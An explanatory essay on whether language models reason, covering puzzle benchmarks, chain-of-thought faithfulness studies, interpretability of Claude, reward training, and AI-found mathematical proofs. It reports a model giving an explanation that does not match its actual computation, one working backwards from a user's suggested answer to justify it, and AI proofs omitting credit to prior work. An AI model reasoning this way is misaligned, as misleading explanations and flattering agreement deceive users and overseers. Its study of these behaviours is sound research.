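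The tests covered only models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids on average. It did well on puzzles about finding the centre (83.3%) and badly on counting (33.3%). Every model solved all ten grids in less than 24% of the puzzles. But if successes had been spread at random over the grids, a model that scored 63.5% would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. So the best models probably had a rule that worked reliably for some puzzles and not for others. These results are from November 2026, but the models are much smaller than the leading companies' systems.

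Two larger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had trouble with ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that the solver has to work out by trying things. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a puzzle in which GPT-5.5 noticed that objects were mirrored, which was the key, but didn't use this and went on to consider whether the puzzle was like Tetris, Frogger or the Tower of Hanoi. Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when the theory was wrong. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that at least two people without special training solved each of the 135 environments, though this doesn't show how many people fail.

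These failures are compatible with Bubeck's claim about GPT-5.5, because a model could be good at carrying out a known procedure and still be bad at finding an unfamiliar one. The procedure for the Tower of Hanoi is famous, and Apple supplied it in some trials, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the model has to discover the procedure.

### What a failed test can show

People also depend on familiar wording. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7. Most people get this wrong, but most succeed when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is about under-age drinking, although the logic is the same. If a drop in performance after a change of wording proved that a system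 could not reason, it would prove the same of most people.

Success on an altered problem is therefore usually easier to interpret than failure. A model that solves many new versions cannot have stored all the answers, though it may have learned a method that works only for that type of problem. Failure may mean that the model lacks the procedure, but the model may also have made an error in applying it or misread the question, or the test software may be at fault. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting answered only 7 of 11 questions about chains of exceptions to rules. The model answered all 11 in a later check, and the paper withdrew the claim and attributed the earlier score to a probable software fault.

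Researchers learn more from a failure if they can see which part of the task went wrong. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and a checker-jumping puzzle. The model must write both its next move and the resulting position, so researchers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the board. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so earlier text cannot confuse it. If a model does well on single moves but badly over hundreds, it has probably learned the rule but lost track of where it was in the puzzle.

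People also lose their place in a procedure. Utsho and colleagues give a worked example of measuring 4 litres with a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug. Their solution ends with 2 litres in the small jug and 5 in the large one, though they say the large jug now holds 4, which would be true after one more pour. Their program for checking the models' answers would have marked this solution as a failure, but nobody would conclude that Utsho and colleagues don't understand the puzzle.

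## What written reasoning, internal workings and training show

A puzzle score shows whether a model reached the right answer, but not how. When a reasoning model writes a page of steps and then a correct answer, the answer may depend on those steps. It may instead come from internal computation that the steps don't record, or the model may have recalled it from training.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. This is separate from whether the text affects the answer, since text can affect an answer without describing how the model reached it.

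### Dots in place of words

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the words in a chain of thought with dots to test whether the words matter. In their main task, 3SUM, a model gets a list of short strings of digits and must say whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three strings add up to 10, and so do the second digits. They trained small models from scratch on ten million examples. On lists of 12 strings, a model that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, close to chance, while a model that first produced a row of dots was right every time.

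Dots can help because a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so more dots allow more calculation. At one dot it can add the first and second strings, at another the first and third, and so on. A later layer of the network can then check whether another string matches any of these sums. The sums are in the model's internal activity and don't appear in the text, which shows only dots.

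The models did not easily learn to use the dots. They succeeded when half of their training examples contained written-out sums of pairs, which a model can calculate in parallel. When the training examples contained only dots, accuracy stayed at about 71%. Dots are also limited in principle, because they allow a model to do more calculations at once but not a longer sequence of them. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model needs to write down intermediate results to solve some problems in which each step depends on the one before. Long proofs seem to involve many such steps, so the reasoning a model writes out for them is unlikely to be filler.

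Commercial models gained nothing from filler dots in 2023, but some larger models now benefit from them without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, report that filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. They also looked for intermediate results inside the model using the logit lens, a method that converts the model's internal state at each layer into the words it would predict from that state. For example, to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the model needs 74 and 6 before it can reach 80. Across many such questions, the first number tended to appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

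To test whether the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal state at the filler positions from one question to another. The questions had the form "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", and the two questions in each pair differed only in the fact they asked about. With 100 dots as filler, the model gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. More often, that answer only became more likely, and its typical rank rose from 96th to 11th. The information at the filler positions therefore affected the model's answer but did not fully determine it.

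### Search records from the wrong maze

A chain of thought can also have meaning, unlike the dots, but be irrelevant to the problem. Valmeekam and Kambhampati trained models to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. For the first model, each training example contained a maze, a correct route and a record of the squares that a standard search program had examined to find that route. For the second, they swapped the records so that each maze came with the record from a different maze. They trained a third model on mazes with correct routes but no search records.

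On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained on routes alone solved 10.0%, the one trained with correct records solved 79.9%, and the one trained with swapped records solved 83.3%. Further training that rewarded correct routes raised the last two scores to 89.6% and 99.5%. The swapped records could not have contained the steps to the solution, so the model must have found its routes in some other way, perhaps because writing the records gave it room to calculate, as the dots did.

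The model with correct records may still have used them. Before the reward training, 97.7% of its correct routes came with a fully valid record. The share fell to 51.8% when the researchers trained a model on shorter searches and tested it on the longest ones, but a single illegal operation made the whole record invalid. Those records had more than 4,000 tokens, at about five per operation, so an error rate of about one in 1,300 operations would be enough to produce the lower figure.

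Reward training did weaken the connection between valid records and correct routes in another pair of models, which had learned from mazes that were more open. In tests on the first kind of maze, it raised the success rate of the model trained on correct records from 40.8% to 63.7%, but the share of that model's correct routes with a valid record fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. This can happen when the reward depends only on the route.

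The same laboratory's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), also criticises people who treat a longer chain of thought as a sign of greater effort. In the maze experiments, the rank correlation between a maze's difficulty and the length of its record was 0.98 for mazes that resembled the training mazes, but 0.02 for an unfamiliar kind of maze.

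### How many steps affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested individual reasoning steps in much larger models. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects. For example, if changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are not, the score is (0.01 + 0.30)/2 = 0.155. The model could do without this step when the earlier ones are intact, but the step can still influence its answer when they are unreliable.

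The researchers, at Northeastern University and Berkeley, call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps hardly reduced accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

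The score may underestimate how much a model relies on its written reasoning. If a model corrects a wrong number, the step will look decorative even if the model used the original number. The method also suits calculations better than decisions about strategy, which may contain no numbers.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for correct answers makes those answers depend more on its written reasoning. They trained a small model on 40 kinds of task, cut off its chain of thought at every point, and measured how early its answer was fixed. Training generally raised accuracy, but on 19 of the tasks the answer came to depend less on the chain of thought. On 18, the trained model's answer was fixed almost before it wrote anything.

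On tasks where the text had little influence, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The text reliably became more important only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. This suggests that the small model's written steps often had little influence because it didn't need them. Yu and colleagues corrected the problem by first training the model on a few good examples of reasoning or by adding a reward for relying on the text.

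### Unfaithful text and real reasoning

William Merrill, who worked on the dots experiment, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." An unfaithful chain of thought is therefore poor evidence either way about whether a model reasoned. The model that solved 3SUM with dots did the necessary computation without describing any of it.

People's explanations can be unfaithful too. A mathematician might see why the triangle lemma holds by picturing a network, then publish a shorter proof that uses matrices. She would still have reasoned, even though the proof doesn't describe how she found the result. A model that wrote "I remember that the answer is *n*²/4" might be describing its method accurately, but it would have recalled the answer without reasoning. To find out whether a model reasoned, researchers have to look for the intermediate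 results instead of relying on the model's explanation.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate reasoning steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a similar sentence.

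Researchers at Anthropic first built a replacement model that approximates Claude with 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced how the features affected one another. The Dallas features activated the Texas features, the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and the two groups together led to "Austin".

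This diagram described the replacement model, so the researchers then tested it on Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

So Claude's answer depended on an intermediate result that it never wrote down. A memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain why inserting California made Claude answer with California's capital. But Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude also used a shortcut, a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Even the longer route relied on two recalled facts, and the reasoning consisted of using the first to choose the second.

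Claude used two sets of features to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation did not match the method Claude had used, but Claude had still calculated the sum.

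The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. Claude had learned a piece of arithmetic that it could use even when the text didn't mention addition.

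In another test, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The prompt included a person's suggested answer of 4. Claude couldn't calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5 and giving the cosine as 0.8. Claude did do the division, but that gave no reason to believe the cosine was 0.8. Internal computation is not enough for genuine reasoning, because the steps also have to support the conclusion.

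The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. It also takes as given which parts of the text the model attends to, so it cannot explain why Claude used the suggested answer at all. Each diagram covers the choice of a single token, and a research proof requires many thousands of such choices.

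### Tracing answers to training documents

Finding the intermediate steps does not show where a model learned them. The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare the two models. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

influence = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*.

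Here *L* is the model's error in predicting the document, and *f* is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer. The gradients ∇*L* and ∇*f* measure how these quantities change as the model's internal numbers change. *H* describes how sharply the model's error on the rest of the training data rises as those numbers change. A score of 1 means the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

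*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It ranked a sample of five million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain, and the mathematical ones involved simple arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations.

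For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The sample included documents with answers to steps in many of the arithmetic questions, but those documents had little influence.

The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included a formula or computer code for finding a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from many documents and applied them to new numbers.

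These results count against the idea that the models looked up their answers, but not against every version of Kambhampati's approximate retrieval, which could include retrieving a procedure. The researchers sampled only a small part of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents with more influence, though they think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. The arithmetic also needed only procedures that people had written down many times, and an open problem may need one that nobody has written down. The models also had no reward training, which might have taught them to combine procedures in new ways.

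### Whether rewards add abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues tested whether reward training gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it has. Their study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), uses pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

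Reward training could make a model more reliable on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and after training it has a 90% chance of solving the first and no chance of solving the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But if a problem counts as solved when any of 50 attempts succeeds, the original model would average 99.5% and the trained one only 50%.

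Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts. The researchers also read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard problems from a set of school arithmetic questions and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them, which suggests that lucky guesses do not explain much of the result. They conclude that reward training mostly makes solutions the model could already produce more likely. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did increase the range of problems it could solve.

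*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) accepts that current reward training can lose solutions, and attributes the loss to borderline problems, which the original model solves only occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to the measure. It proposes counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that reward training does promote correct reasoning.

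A more basic difficulty is that the limit of a model's ability depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a proof with enough attempts. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the original model gets each right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem on a single attempt is about one in a million, so even 1,024 attempts would give it only a 0.1% chance. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will solve the problem on 36% of single attempts. Training has only made existing steps more likely, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

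*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined whether reward training teaches models to combine steps in new ways, using a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, (8 − 5) × (3 + 4) makes 21. After reward training, a model could handle more numbers than it had in training and use arrangements of operations that were not in its training. It had more trouble with nested expressions such as 8 × (5 − (4 − 3)).

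Other experiments found narrower gains. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reward training, but they usually failed problems that required two of those skills together. They scored near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. The smallest model scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on separate problems, and the largest scored 78%, compared with 58%.

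*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests why the results differ. Its model learned to solve chains of three to five problems through reward training, but only if earlier training had included examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples it did not improve, although it could already solve each part separately. The paper notes that another team taught models to combine skills they already had, so the examples may not always be necessary.

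All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that proved theorems in 2026, which may also have been trained differently. But if reward training does need examples of combination to build on, published mathematics contains plenty, because most proofs join several earlier results. A model could therefore learn from human work both which ideas to combine and how to combine them.

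## How new the ideas are in proofs found by AI

Anyone can compare a model's published proof with earlier human work to see how much of the proof was already in print, and so how much the model had to add. The comparison does not settle how the model found an idea.

### Old solutions to open problems

Sometimes a problem that AI appears to have solved first had already been solved. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists more than 1,000 of Paul Erdős's problems. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a solution to Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved by itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had solved it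 in a 1977 paper. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 problems listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Solutions to most of the ten problems in Sébastien Bubeck's misunderstood post were also found in existing literature.

Finding a forgotten paper is a useful form of retrieval. It is less clear whether Problem 333 is a case of retrieval, because the model may not have drawn on the 1977 paper.

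*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a scale that Terence Tao uses for proofs found by AI. At one end, the model reproduces a solution that is already in the literature. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged old ones.

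Price later used ChatGPT to solve Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that earlier attempts began by translating the problem into probability theory. ChatGPT's proof kept the problem in its original terms, and Tao found in it an implicit link between whole numbers and probability. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result "reasonably interesting". He had not thought that of the models' earlier Erdős solutions. Castelvecchi judged that models were still mostly rehashing techniques from the literature. His article came out on 21 May 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

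### The unit distance problem and Erdős's grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance in the grid and shrinking the grid until that distance became one unit.

In a grid of whole-number points, for example, a point has neighbours at distance √325 because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways: 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15². Each sum gives eight neighbours, because the two numbers can be swapped and either can be negative, so every point far enough from the edge has 24 neighbours at this distance. A large grid of *n* points therefore has about 12*n* such pairs.

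The number 325 works well because it equals 5 × 5 × 13, and 5 and 13 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by a new prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours, but it also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be larger. With the best choice, the number of pairs is about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) for some constant *c*. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* increases, because log log *n* grows without limit, though very slowly.

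Erdős conjectured that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart is at most *n* raised to an exponent that approaches 1 as *n* grows. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best known upper limit, from 1984, is about *n*^(4/3) pairs. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε greater than 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + ε) such pairs.

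### How the disproof works

The *Remarks*, by Alon and eight colleagues, gives a simplified version of the argument. It treats each point of the plane as a complex number, so two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1. Dividing a complex number by its mirror image always gives a number with absolute value 1. For example, (2 + *i*)/(2 − *i*) = (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has absolute value 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Erdős's grid consists of the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, and the prime 5 is useful there because it factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). His method needs more and larger primes to produce more numbers of absolute value 1.

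The disproof keeps the same primes and changes the number system. A number field contains all the fractions, some further numbers such as *i* or √2, and everything that arithmetic can make from them. Its degree, a measure of its size, is 2 for the field with *i* and 4 for the field with both *i* and √2. The proof uses a sequence of fields whose degree, 2*f*, grows without limit. In each field, the prime 101 splits into *f* pairs of mirror-image factors. These factors are ideals, which take the place of prime numbers in such fields. For each pair, the proof raises one factor to any power from 0 to *k* and chooses the power of its mirror image so that the two powers add up to *k*. With *k* + 1 choices for each of the *f* pairs, a single prime gives (*k* + 1)^*f* different products.

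The ideals of a field fall into a finite number *h* of classes. An ideal may not correspond to a single number, but the ratio of two ideals in the same class does. By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains at least (*k* + 1)^*f*/*h* of the products. Taking the ratio of each of these to one fixed member of the class gives that many numbers, and dividing each number by its mirror image gives a number of absolute value 1.

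This works only if *h* grows no faster than the number of products. The discriminant of a field measures how thinly its whole numbers are spread, and the root discriminant adjusts this measure for the degree. The root discriminant can easily grow with the degree. But in the 1960s Golod and Shafarevich showed that there are infinite towers of fields, each containing the one before, in which it stays below a fixed bound *r*. In the simplified proof *r* is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, or 510,510. Then *h* is at most *r*^(2*f*), which leaves at least ((*k* + 1)/*r*²)^*f* elements of absolute value 1. If *k* is large enough, this number grows exponentially with *f*.

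The last step turns these elements into points in the plane. A number that contains √2 has two readings, because √2 could mean 1.414… or −1.414… and the arithmetic would work either way. The fields in the proof have *f* readings as complex numbers, counting each reading and its complex conjugate as one, so each number in the field becomes a point with *f* complex coordinates. The proof takes all the points in a window, which limits the size of every coordinate. It uses a type of field in which a number with absolute value 1 in one reading has absolute value 1 in every reading. Adding one of the special elements therefore moves a point by exactly one unit in every coordinate, and if the point started far enough inside the window, it lands on another point of the set. The proof then keeps only one coordinate of each point. This puts all the points in an ordinary plane, where they remain distinct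 and the pairs are still one unit apart.

The set has at most *C*^*f* points, and an average point has at least *A*^*f* neighbours, where *C* and *A* are constants greater than 1. If *n* = *C*^*f*, then *A*^*f* = *n*^(log *A*/log *C*), which is a fixed power of *n*. With *C* = 100 and *A* = 2, for instance, a point would have about *n*^0.15 neighbours.

The actual constants are far worse. In the simplified proof, *k* is about 7.6 × 10^17, *C* is about 36 × 101^(4*k*), and *A* exceeds 1 by less than one part in 10^18. The resulting exponent, 1 + 6.24 × 10^-38, is enough to disprove the conjecture, but *n* would need more than 10^36 digits before the arrangement had twice as many pairs as a row of points. The model's own proof gave no explicit exponent. OpenAI reported that Will Sawin of Princeton had raised the exponent to about 1.014, which reduces the number of points needed for twice as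 many pairs to about 3 × 10^21.

### Where the ingredients came from

Alon and colleagues traced most of the ingredients to earlier work.

| Ingredient | Earlier work | Change in the disproof |
|---|---|---|
| Points built from numbers of absolute value 1 | Erdős's grid, 1946 | The field varies instead of the primes |
| Pigeonhole count over classes of ideals | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, recording an idea they shared with Michel and Soundararajan | They needed one element, and the disproof needs many |
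| Infinite towers with bounded root discriminant | Golod and Shafarevich | None |
| Towers in which chosen primes split | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna | The model used a weaker version |
| Lattices made from such towers | Lenstra on codes, Litsyn and Tsfasman on sphere packing | The points end up in a plane |

The model had to supply the plan that connects these ingredients. Alon and colleagues consider it novel to let the degree go to infinity. This was a natural step for codes and sphere packing, which already involve many dimensions, but the unit distance problem is about a plane. They also say that the two lemmas used to produce the elements of absolute value 1 and turn them into points are new.

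Sawin explains why specialists could easily miss the plan. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one richer field and take more and more of its points. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever field is chosen, so there is no apparent reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman, in his own failed attempt, used a varying family of fields but kept their degree bounded. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered this "very scary" and knew that it often fails.

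The model's proof was also harder than necessary. It used many primes where Sawin later needed one, and it carefully balanced the number of primes against the root discriminant. Published work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna would have made that balancing unnecessary. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the model's chain of thought probably shows that it used their papers. If so, the model adapted what it took from them but missed the stronger result, which looks like recombination rather than copying.

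### How the nine mathematicians judge the idea

Bloom was surprised by the result, but less so when he learned that it was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's construction. He thinks people had missed it because a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

1. spend significant time on the conjecture;
2. try seriously to disprove it, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
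3. think it worth the effort to generalise the grid to other number fields;
4. know enough class field theory to see that existing results supply the towers.

The last of these is about knowledge, and the others are about where to direct effort, which Poincaré considered the essential part of invention. Bloom attributes the model's success to "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

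To apply his measure of difficulty, Timothy Gowers wrote out some of the hints an expert would need. The first is to look for a counterexample, which takes one bit to encode but counts for more because hardly anyone expected it to work. Another is to generalise the known construction. A third, from Sawin, is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime ideals bounded in size. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. But he thinks a proof of the conjecture would have needed a major new idea, like the unexpected tools that Larry Guth and Nets Katz introduced to solve a related problem about distances.

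Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release, or 21%, were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs. This counts against the view, which Gowers's contrast might suggest, that models succeed mainly where they can keep trying constructions until one works. However, a general proof can also need only a few short hints.

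Arul Shankar, who credits the model with original ideas, says its proof differs from Erdős's approach in two ways. It fixes the primes and varies the field, which is familiar in parts of number theory. It also uses a tower of fields, which is much less common, especially in a problem of fixed dimension. Shankar and Bloom agree about the mathematics and differ mainly over what to call it.

Melanie Matchett Wood claims that assembled experts would have found a counterexample, but she adds that without the model's proof, nobody had any particular reason to look for one or to bring together people with the right expertise. Her imaginary group also starts with the instruction to find a counterexample, which is Gowers's first hint. So her argument shows that the mathematics was within human reach, but the model still gets credit for looking in the right place.

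Later work gives the most useful evidence on whether the construction is a new concept. Bloom wrote in May that it offered no powerful new tools for geometry. Soon afterwards he and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove, for real numbers, another conjecture of Erdős, which says that a set of numbers cannot have both few sums and few products. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists their paper and four others as research that followed from the original disproof. Point sets from fields of growing degree are becoming a concept in their own right, judged by whether they help with problems they were not designed for. I would still call the original disproof a recombination, but its central idea is new and reusable.

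### A non-sofic group

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of its model Astra. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes 249 pages of manuscripts and complete Lean proofs of all ten. OpenAI said finding the solutions cost about $2,000. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts.

One result concerns groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite piece of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy (Rényi Institute, 2026). Mathematicians had wondered for about 25 years whether every group is sofic, and the model constructed one that is not.

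*A torsion-free non-sofic group* (Fournier-Facio, 2026) analyzes the proof. The core of the proof is a proposition about a group *G* with two subgroups, Γ and *J*. Γ has a form of rigidity called property (T), and every element of *J* commutes with every element of Γ. Under some further conditions, if *G* is sofic, then every finite piece of *J*'s multiplication table must occur exactly, not just approximately, in some finite group. The model chose a *G* in which *J* is Thompson's group *V*, a well-known group whose multiplication table has finite pieces that occur in no finite group, so *G* cannot be sofic.

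The proposition relies crucially on a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. To find a suitable *G*, the model used Leavitt algebras. Two mathematicians had independently noticed in 2004 that these algebras are connected to Thompson's groups. On the evening of the announcement, Fournier-Facio posted a different construction that avoids Leavitt algebras and uses only what he had known two days earlier. Because he could replace the model's method of finding *G* with a fairly standard argument, he concludes that the proposition is the main novelty.

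He thinks the proposition itself is more novel than the model's proof of it. Experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the proposition, but might not have thought to state it. The earlier theorem has many possible stronger versions. Many are surely false, and many others may be true but useless. He writes that models have fewer constraints on their time, so they can "throw things at the wall and see what sticks".

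Fournier-Facio describes the proof as recombination plus a well-chosen new statement, and says that choosing the statement was the hard part. Thom called the key step "creative and at the same time elementary". Within a week, he and Kun had used the proposition to construct non-sofic groups in a more robust way. In October, *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) built on a different construction by OpenAI. Specialists have reused the ideas, as they did with the unit distance construction.

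### Missing citations and the charge of misconduct

Another of the ten results sets an upper limit on how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends on an argument that is presented as original but first appeared in a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator. Miller called the omission of credit deliberate and said, "It seems completely systematic to me, and it points to research misconduct."

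The complaint about the non-sofic group was instead about OpenAI's announcement, which said that all ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. That claim ignored the papers by Kun and Thom. Fournier-Facio said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those papers in the manuscript, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI withdrew the claim two days after the announcement. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper.

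The reply does not address Miller's paper. A missing citation is not enough evidence for his charge that the omission was deliberate, because a model can leave out a source that no one at the company knows about. Intent matters less for judging novelty than whether the argument was already in print. If Miller is right, the model retrieved or rediscovered the central argument, although the bounds it obtained with that argument are new.

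Wood had raised the same problem in May. The unit distance paper failed to cite closely related work. If a person had written it, she says, mathematicians would have assumed that the author found those ideas independently, because professional norms require people to cite what influenced them. But a model is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work", so readers can't tell from a missing citation whether it drew on that source.

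The ideas in an AI's proof may come from unpublished work as well as published papers. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that Thom has asked whether his private ChatGPT sessions were in Astra's training data, and that he considers OpenAI's answer misleading. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before publication, and that it had accessed no specific user data. If private sessions were in the training data, a literature search would not reveal any borrowing from them.

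For some of the other results, specialists were still working out what was new. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen asked whether any expert found the calculations in the quantum proof familiar. He complained that the manuscript has pages of routine preparation and then introduces what he considers the crucial step as if it were obvious. OpenAI also published an account of how the model arrived at each proof, but it describes these accounts as the model's reconstructions, so they are not a record of what the model tried.

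### Research problems with unpublished answers

The First Proof challenge avoids some of this detective work by using problems with unpublished solutions. For the first round, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues took ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted while people tried them (*First Proof*, 2026). The Harvard Mathematics Department puts the combined score at six or more out of ten. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt says "maybe eight", and adds that the models produced thousands of pages of garbage. The organisers did not grade the answers, and they often could not tell how much people had helped the models.

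*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organisers ran themselves. Mathematicians contributed problems whose proofs were at most eight pages long and had never been online, and promised not to discuss them with an AI system that might keep the conversation. The organisers first tried the problems on several public models. They dropped one problem because it followed immediately from a published result, and another at its author's request after a model found a paper that nearly answered it. Four systems then had 24 hours to answer the ten remaining problems without human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

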